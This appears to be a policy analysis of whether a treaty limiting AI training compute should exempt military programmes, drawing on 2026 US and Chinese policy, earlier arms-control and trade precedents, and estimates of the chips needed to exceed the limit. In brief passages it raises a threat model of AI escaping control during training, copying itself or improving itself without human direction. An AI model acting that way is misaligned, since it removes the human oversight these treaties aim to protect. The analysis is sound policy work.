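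Verification affects the other half of the condition, A's confidence that B's military is refraining. Suppose that confidence is initially 40%, which is too low when the expected loss is 2. Inspectors then search B's military data centres using a method that would detect a secret programme 80% of the time and never give a false positive. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 77%, and refraining becomes the better choice. If the treaty exempts military sites from inspection, the inspectors visit only companies, and A learns almost nothing about B's army from a clean result. A's confidence stays near 40%, so A trains. In this case, the exemption would cause the race that both states requested it to insure against.

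The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that A's own programme is no safer than B's. A leader who thinks that only foreign programmes are dangerous would subtract the loss only when B trains, and so would always do better by training, just as with no risk at all. The other is that a second programme adds no danger. If each programme separately brought an expected loss of 2, two of them would bring both states a loss of 4, and A would get −2 by matching B's training but −1 by staying out. A leader who believed that would refrain even if B were certain to cheat, and would have no use for an exemption. The strict version of the view that fear of losing control makes an exemption pointless therefore requires believing that training adds danger even after someone else has started, and that the added danger outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind.

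### What Washington did in 2026

American policy in 2026 came closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have asked companies to show the government their most capable models 90 days before release. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want anything to get in the way of that lead. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the version signed in June cut the period to 30 days and kept the disclosure voluntary. The order also rules out mandatory licensing of new models. In September the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A government that will not license its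 AI companies is unlikely to sign a treaty limiting their training soon, so nobody in Washington has yet had to say publicly whether the armed forces would need an exemption.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has been more open about what it wants. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. As Defense One notes, access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing a model's ability to break into classified systems. All three mainly involve inference, which a training limit would not restrict. Kosiba's remark is therefore evidence that the agency wants the best existing models, but only indirect evidence that it would want to train larger ones.

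Anthropic's model Mythos shows why the NSA would want an exemption. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. The NSA declined to comment, so Rudd's view is public only through Warner. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a more cautious account from an unnamed official. In a joint test by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Even the ability to find vulnerabilities that quickly would interest a spy agency. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA uses Mythos experimentally to test the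 defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

The NSA has also learned what it is like to depend on a company that the government restricts. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers, and parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. A treaty that stopped companies from training better models would let the agency keep existing ones but leave it with nothing newer to buy, so its managers would have good reason to ask for the right to train their own.

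The June order also made much of the government's knowledge about dangerous models secret. It directs the NSA to maintain a classified test of models' hacking ability. A company can decline to hand over its model early, but it cannot refuse the test, and the agency may withhold the result from the company. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its findings. Governments have sound reasons not to publicize which models are good at breaking into computers. But mutual restraint in the assurance game depends on a shared belief in the danger, and secret tests in one country do not help create that belief in another.

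VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the administration had gone further in private than in public. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did. The government has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so it is willing to slow companies down when it sees a specific danger. One danger officials feared was a form of misuse, that China might steal the results. There is no sign that the NSA, whose headquarters houses some of the world's most advanced codebreaking, stopped any similar work of its own. A treaty with a military exemption would formalise roughly this arrangement, limiting companies while leaving the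 agency free to continue.

### Human control of weapons and limits on training

Chinese leaders have spoken more readily about boundaries, though in very general terms. In late 2025 President Xi Jinping proposed a global body to govern AI (Reuters, *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's post that he wanted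 to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the article interprets as a sign of continued opposition to guardrails.

None of these remarks mentions China's own armed forces, but China did address military AI in an earlier position paper, written for a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapon systems under human control, while accepting that they would develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence. A promise not to seek absolute advantage is closer in aim to a training limit than anything Washington has offered. But it sets no limit on computation and provides for no inspectors, and each state would judge for itself what counts as absolute.

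When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent was more specific about military use, but his wording varied. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, but the other two might not. Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that included the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The one clear precedent is from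 November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Such promises cover how an army uses a finished model, while a training limit covers how large a model anyone may create, so a state could keep either commitment and break the other. An air force could have an officer approve every strike that a model proposes, even though it trained that model with a thousand times the permitted computation. Another could stay far below the limit and let a small model fire without human approval. An officer's approval also doesn't help if the system escapes control earlier, while engineers are still training or testing it. Bessent said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and added that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Both governments can therefore keep to the understanding's terms while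 their militaries train models of any size, which probably helps explain why they could agree on it.

The British proposal deals more directly with the fear of losing control of AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A leader who fears this danger has less reason than most to want an exemption, since AI that improves itself would be no easier to stop in a military laboratory. But the compact's announced themes do not include a limit on training, and they leave open whether the independent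 checks would cover the Ministry of Defence or GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

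## What happened when earlier treaties exempted military programmes?

Earlier treaties that exempted military activities had mixed results. The clause that lets states remove submarine fuel from international nuclear inspection dates from the early 1970s, but no state has used it yet. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions, and the superpowers moved their testing underground. The biological weapons convention allows protective work but does not specify how much, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a vast germ-weapons programme while a party to it.

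### Nuclear weapons and submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, exempts five states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear powers because they had exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cut-off date of 1967. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five promise not to help other states acquire such weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which they must give up their own.

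The five nuclear-weapon states got these terms because they already had the weapons and would not have agreed to give them up, but France and China still did not join the treaty until 1992. All five voluntarily accept some inspections. In a statement on Australia's submarine plans, the IAEA (2023) described the "voluntary offer" agreements under which Britain and the United States report transfers of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons. Both countries can exclude facilities from these agreements for national security reasons.

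The states exempt from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban kept building nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The treaty has worked much better for the states bound by the ban. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. The exemption was tolerable because the treaty's main aim was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and the five exempt arsenals did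 not defeat that aim.

States without nuclear weapons have a much narrower exemption. The NPT bans them from having nuclear explosives and requires safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities, but a warship's reactor falls into neither category. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) concludes that the treaty therefore permits naval reactors, however highly enriched their fuel. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), Italy was interested in a nuclear-powered naval transport and the Netherlands in nuclear-powered attack submarines. Neither country built these vessels, but their interest led negotiators to include the exemption in paragraph 14 of the agreement.

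Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use must tell the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into a weapon while outside safeguards. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Under the IAEA text, the agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

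The IAEA's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors should approve each arrangement. According to Mayhew, the drafting committee refused because the NPT allowed such uses and no state should be able to block one that it disliked. States must therefore declare the fuel, but inspectors do not check it while it is exempt. The danger is that a state could make a bomb from the fuel during that period. The core of a British or American submarine reactor holds hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb.

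Yet nobody used the clause, paragraph 14, for half a century. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recorded that Canada gave up its preparations in the late 1980s and that no state had ever successfully invoked it. Nuclear submarines are extremely expensive, and a government that wanted a secret bomb would gain little by first telling the IAEA that it was withdrawing uranium.

Three states now want to use the exemption. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna has explained that the country's partners may transfer nuclear material only once an arrangement with the IAEA is in place. Talks were still going on in June 2026, according to the mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026), and IAEA inspectors had visited sites connected with the programme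 and taken environmental samples. China has repeatedly put the plan on the agenda of the IAEA's board. The British foreign ministry's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) records that in September the three partners called it "categorically false" that they would bypass the board, and promised to bring it the finished arrangement. The board will therefore probably examine the first use of paragraph 14, even though the drafters deliberately left the board out.

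Brazil has a similar clause, Article 13 of an agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspection agency. Brazil reported in its *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (Delegation of Brazil, 2026) that it had been negotiating "special procedures" since 2022. These are meant to keep Brazil's technology and the operations of its planned nuclear submarine secret while letting the IAEA confirm that nobody has diverted the fuel. A Brazilian working paper published by the United Nations describes the procedures as applying while the fuel is in use, so Brazil envisages modified checks rather than none. There is time to settle the details, since Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late.

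South Korea formally asked the IAEA for talks in September 2026, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports, and hopes to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s. It has American consent for fuel enriched to less than 20%, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). Brazil also plans to use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a practical bomb, whereas Australia's fuel would not. An analysis in InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every later applicant. Mayhew agrees that the first arrangement will become the yardstick, but expects arrangements to differ with the type of fuel and the state's access to it.

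### Biological and chemical weapons

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exemption depends on purpose, so an army may grow anthrax to test a vaccine or a detector. The convention does not specify how much anthrax a vaccine programme needs, and it provides for no inspectors. A party that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

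Governments accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspections because Moscow opposed intrusive ones and Western officials doubted that inspectors would find much, since a fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon. The United States had also already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military value beside its nuclear arsenal.

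Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth, but no country had the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

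The Soviet programme broke the convention, so it was not strictly exempt. Its main cover was also civilian. Biopreparat could have posed as a drug company even if the convention had banned all protective work by armies. The lack of inspections probably mattered more, because without them the cover story did not have to be very good. Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

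The Biological Weapons Convention's exemption for protective work has also caused disputes. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered. American officials considered this work defensive because they wanted to know what they might face. Critics replied that Article I bans delivery devices in a separate clause, which has no protective exception. An outsider who saw only the laboratory could not easily have told this work from the early stages of a weapons programme.

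Governments wrote a much tighter exemption into the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The treaty binds both armies and companies, and forbids chemical weapons "under any circumstances". A state may make small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, to test gas masks and antidotes, but it may hold no more than one tonne of them for protection, medicine and research combined. It may make them for protective purposes at one small declared facility and at one other, which is limited to 10 kilograms a year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit both facilities.

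The one-tonne ceiling suits a treaty against chemical warfare between states, because a tonne is very little to an army. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty. The ceiling would suit a treaty against terrorism much less well, since terrorists can kill with far less than a tonne. The sect that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people with a few litres of impure sarin.

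By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, over 72,000 tonnes. Cheating has continued on a smaller scale. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined the treaty in 2013. The British government says two Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok to try to kill a former spy in Salisbury in March 2018, about six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks. These attackers did not need the protective exemption, because they relied on stocks or production that their governments had hidden.

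The Chemical Weapons Convention also has gaps. Any party may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, including a military base, and the host cannot lawfully refuse, although it may limit what the inspectors see. No party had demanded one by 2025. American law lets the president turn away inspectors on national security grounds, an exemption the treaty does not contain. The treaty also permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian security forces pumped a fentanyl-like gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties did not declare the use of such chemicals as aerosols inconsistent with law enforcement until December 2021, when they voted 85 to 10 with 33 abstentions.

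### Nuclear tests after 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. This exemption depends on where a test takes place, but only states with military ambitions had much use for it.

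The three governments had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the air but could not easily distinguish a small underground one from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in the Senate on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and Kennedy agreed.

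The Arms Control Association's yearly tally shows what followed.

| | Tests up to the end of 1962 | Tests in 1963 | Tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 47 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| **Total** | **544** | **47** | **1,199** |

The three states carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. They averaged about 41 tests a year from 1964 until the last American test in 1992, up from about 30 a year from 1945 to 1962. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty, but carried out all its tests underground afterwards. Some of the tests helped develop the compact warheads that let a single missile strike several cities.

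The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty largely succeeded if its aim was to stop radioactive fallout. Tests had roughly doubled the radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere, and the level began to fall in the mid-1960s, although France and China did not sign and went on testing in the open air for years. If the aim was to slow the arms race, as many supporters hoped, the exemption for underground tests removed most of the treaty's value. An exemption from a limit on AI training might likewise leave one purpose of the limit almost intact and ruin another.

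### Military emissions and trade

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gases, and a decision that governments adopted alongside it exempted some military emissions. The protocol itself does not mention armed forces. Under the decision, national totals exclude emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping and from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter, but include emissions from tanks and bases at home. The Pentagon had pressed for these terms, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

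The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the formal exemption, but it lets each state set its own target and doesn't require states to report military emissions separately. Many governments fold them into other categories or leave gaps. Two research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that armed forces cause about 5.5% of the world's emissions, but states report so little that the true share could be much higher or lower. If the estimate is right, a total exemption for armies would leave about 94% of emissions that climate policy could still cover. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether it comes from a fighter jet or a lorry, so exempting a small polluter does little harm.

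The security exemption in trade law is the easiest for a state to declare for itself. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), written in 1947, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The drafters wanted to allow for real security needs without letting governments use security as an excuse to protect their industries.

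For decades governments rarely invoked the article. In one odd case, Sweden limited shoe imports in 1975, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. It dropped the limits two years later. Governments probably held back more from fear of retaliation than because of the article's wording, since any government that stretched the exception encouraged its trading partners to do the same.

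In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled for the first time on how far a state may decide for itself that security justifies a trade restriction. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security matter, and the United States agreed. The panel held that it could check whether a war or emergency existed. It said a state mostly decides for itself what its essential security interests are and what they require, but must do so in good faith, and the measure must have some plausible connection to those interests. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014.

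The ruling did little to restrain a government determined to use the exception. In 2018 the United States had put tariffs on steel and aluminium, including metal from its allies, citing national security. In December 2022, WTO panels found no emergency of the kind Article XXI requires. Washington rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new judges. In 2025 the United States doubled the steel tariff to 50% and put tariffs on cars as well, again citing national security.

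### Why some exemptions stayed small

| Treaty rule | Form of exemption | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, five nuclear powers | By actor | Voluntary, with exclusions for national security | Arsenals grew until 1986, then shrank; few other states armed |
| Paragraph 14, submarine fuel | From checking, after a declaration | State reports quantity and composition | No arrangement yet; three states seek one |
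| Biological weapons | By purpose, with no stated quantity | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | By purpose, with a one-tonne ceiling | Declarations and inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some hidden use |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | By place | Detection from abroad | Testing moved underground and increased |
| Military emissions | By activity under Kyoto; patchy reporting under Paris | Weak | Size uncertain, perhaps 5.5% of emissions |
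| GATT Article XXI | By the state's own declaration | Panels, after a complaint | Rare for decades, then much wider use |

The biological and chemical weapons conventions both allow protective work, but only the chemical one sets a numerical limit on it and provides for inspections. These measures very likely help keep the exemption small, because an inspector who finds two tonnes of sarin can report a breach of the limit without having to prove what the army meant to do with it. They may not be enough on their own.

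But by the 1990s most armies had also lost interest in chemical weapons, which do little against troops with masks and suits. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons badly enough to deceive the world for almost two decades, and it might have hidden them from inspectors too. How much governments wanted to do what a treaty restricted or exempted explains much of the rest of the table. Hardly any country could afford nuclear submarines, so paragraph 14 stayed unused. Weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, so they moved their tests underground within months. The United States became keener on tariffs between 1947 and 2018, while the text of Article XXI stayed the same.

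Demand for military AI is high, so negotiators could not count on a lack of interest from armies to keep an exempt programme small. The chemical convention offers the best model for limiting its size. A treaty might let each defence ministry do one training run a year, of up to 10^25 FLOP, at one declared data centre that inspectors may visit. That is ten times the limit for companies in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An exemption for anything with a defence purpose would be closer to the biological convention and would depend just as heavily on trust.

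### Where the comparison with AI training fails

A tonne of sarin is no deadlier today than it was in 1993, but developers get more from a given amount of computation every year. If the gain is threefold a year, then two years from now a military programme with a fixed allowance of 10^25 FLOP could train a model that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. Scher and colleagues expect their limit to weaken in this way, which is one reason they would also restrict research into better training methods. To offset these gains, a military allowance would have to shrink regularly, and the ministry benefiting from it would have to agree each time. If the treaty restricted such research only outside the armed forces, an exempt laboratory could also make the gains that everyone else had given up.

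Chips resemble uranium more closely than training runs do, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to track chips from the factory onwards and monitor how their owners use them, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Such a system would probably need an equivalent of paragraph 14, because armies would want chips for secret but lawful inference.

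The nuclear version of that clause works partly because inspectors can measure the amount and composition of the fuel that comes back from a submarine, and missing material is evidence of cheating. If a chip comes back after three years in a military data centre, inspectors can't tell by looking at it whether its owner used it to answer soldiers' questions or to train a model far above the limit, unless it carries a tamper-proof log. Reactor fuel is also partly used up over the years, but a model trained during those three years can be copied in full before the chips go back.

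Past treaties are also weaker evidence than they seem that governments would accept limits on themselves. Finke suggests that fear of nuclear war persuaded states to accept IAEA inspections, an unprecedented degree of international control, and assumes that leaders negotiating an AI limit would feel a similar fear. He cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Yet less than a year after that crisis, Kennedy accepted a test ban that let his own weapons laboratories keep testing underground. Most of the states that submitted to compulsory inspections under the NPT had no nuclear weapons. Governments have greatly feared a technology and still exempted the states that lead in it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be harder to achieve, because the United States and China would run it together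 but would both have to obey its limit.

The earlier cases also differ from AI in how an exempt programme could do harm. A warhead in an American silo or a tonne of sarin in a Russian depot mostly endangers people if somebody decides to use it, and deterrence and law can influence that decision. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk shows that accidents were a danger too, but anthrax does not spread easily from person to person, and the outbreak ended within weeks. A model that escaped its developers' control could go on copying itself, and no exempt programme under the last century's treaties is known to have failed in that way.

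## Could an exempt programme train a model above the limit?

An exempt programme could easily exceed a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because some governments already own enough chips and others could rent them. Matching the largest commercial models would be much harder, and no defence ministry or intelligence agency is publicly known to have trained a model of that size from scratch. A government could also hire a company to train a model, or train an existing commercial model further. The American evidence from 2026 mostly concerns existing models.

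### How many chips would it take?

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed the run achieves, and how long it lasts:

FLOP = chips × 9.89 × 10^14 per second × utilisation × seconds

The large number is the top speed of an H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, since chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, which is realistic for a large run, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and 1,000 of them reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The figures from Scher and colleagues for sixteen chips imply a rate 2.5 times as high, so the times below are conservative estimates.

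| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster | 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 40 years |
| Medium cluster | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| Equinox (US government) | about 25,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 19 months |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 6 months |
| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | 130,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 4 months |
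| Solstice (US government) | about 250,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | about 1.1 million | 40 minutes | 6 hours | 13 days |

The company figures are estimates by Epoch AI. The government figures are planned sizes, and count each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as 2.5 H100s. Each row assumes that one run uses the whole site. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the formula uses 16-bit, so the times for anything other than H100s are approximate. A developer could train faster in 8-bit.

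A medium cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 0.06% of the 16 million or so that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The cost of computing time would not deter a defence ministry either. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, one of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $700 million.

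These figures cover only the final run. Developers first run many smaller experiments to find which methods work, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such work. If experiments took four times as much computation as the final run, a ministry with 10,000 chips would need about five months to produce a 10^25 FLOP model. It could save some of that time by copying published methods.

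### Governments with their own machines

In May 2025 the largest known public-sector AI supercomputer was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, it had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the largest company machine. Colossus had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so El Capitan had fewer than 50,000. With 40,000, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under a day and one of 10^25 FLOP in about a week, if the weapons scientists stopped using it for that long.

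The US government plans larger machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two for Argonne National Laboratory: Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. NVIDIA (2025) listed security, science and energy as uses for Solstice, and expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. Verdict reports that both could train large frontier models. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, is to get two machines, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes the chips for both as suitable for AI and conventional scientific computing.

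All these laboratories belong to the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, and private contractors or universities run them. An exemption that named only the defence ministry would therefore not cover the American machines that could most easily train a model above the limit. An exemption for the whole Energy Department would also cover much civilian science.

Public institutions have already trained language models above 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, which it trained on chips rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same rule, Apertus, which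 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models would have broken the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, although neither is a military model and each used only about a hundredth of Grok 4's computation. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Switzerland is among the leaders in AI.

More states may soon be able to do the same. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes many governments moving quickly to build their own cloud computing, datasets and advanced models. But public computing capacity has grown more slowly than private capacity. By Epoch AI's count, companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

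Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and may reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its current capacity is only 7% of Colossus 2's, but it is enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in four days. The Chinese state also had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to Hanso (2025). A shortage of chips would thus keep the Chinese army from matching the largest American training runs for some time, but not from exceeding a low limit. This evidence doesn't show that the army is training a model above the limit or plans to.

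### Companies working under defence contracts

Companies have most of the chips and nearly all the experience of very large runs, so a contract with one would be the quickest way for a ministry to get its own frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, and a ministry could do the same.

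The Pentagon already pays AI companies to build tools for it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, draws on more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for uses that ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". At the rent assumed above, one such contract could pay for more than ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, though not for one the size of Grok 4's. But a company can build a planning tool around a model it already has, so the contracts are much better evidence that companies would work on military AI than that the Pentagon wants them to train a new model from scratch.

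The agreements of May 2026 are weaker evidence of training, because they are for deploying AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which means inference rather than training. DefenseScoop (2026) lists eight companies that agreed: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (The Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* counts seven.) The agreements could still make a later training contract easier to arrange, since four of the eight are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

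Companies also provide money and computing to the government. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the consortium behind the Genesis Mission. The mission links AI with the supercomputers of the national laboratories, including the laboratories that design warheads. If government scientists trained a model there with a company's credits and software, an inspector would find it hard to say whether the model was the government's or the company's.

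### More training for an existing model

The clearest evidence of military training plans concerns existing models. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, companies would copy a model into an accredited data centre and train it there on material such as surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with security clearances might see it in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that officials planned to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had covered only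 older models for analysing images and data that anyone could buy.

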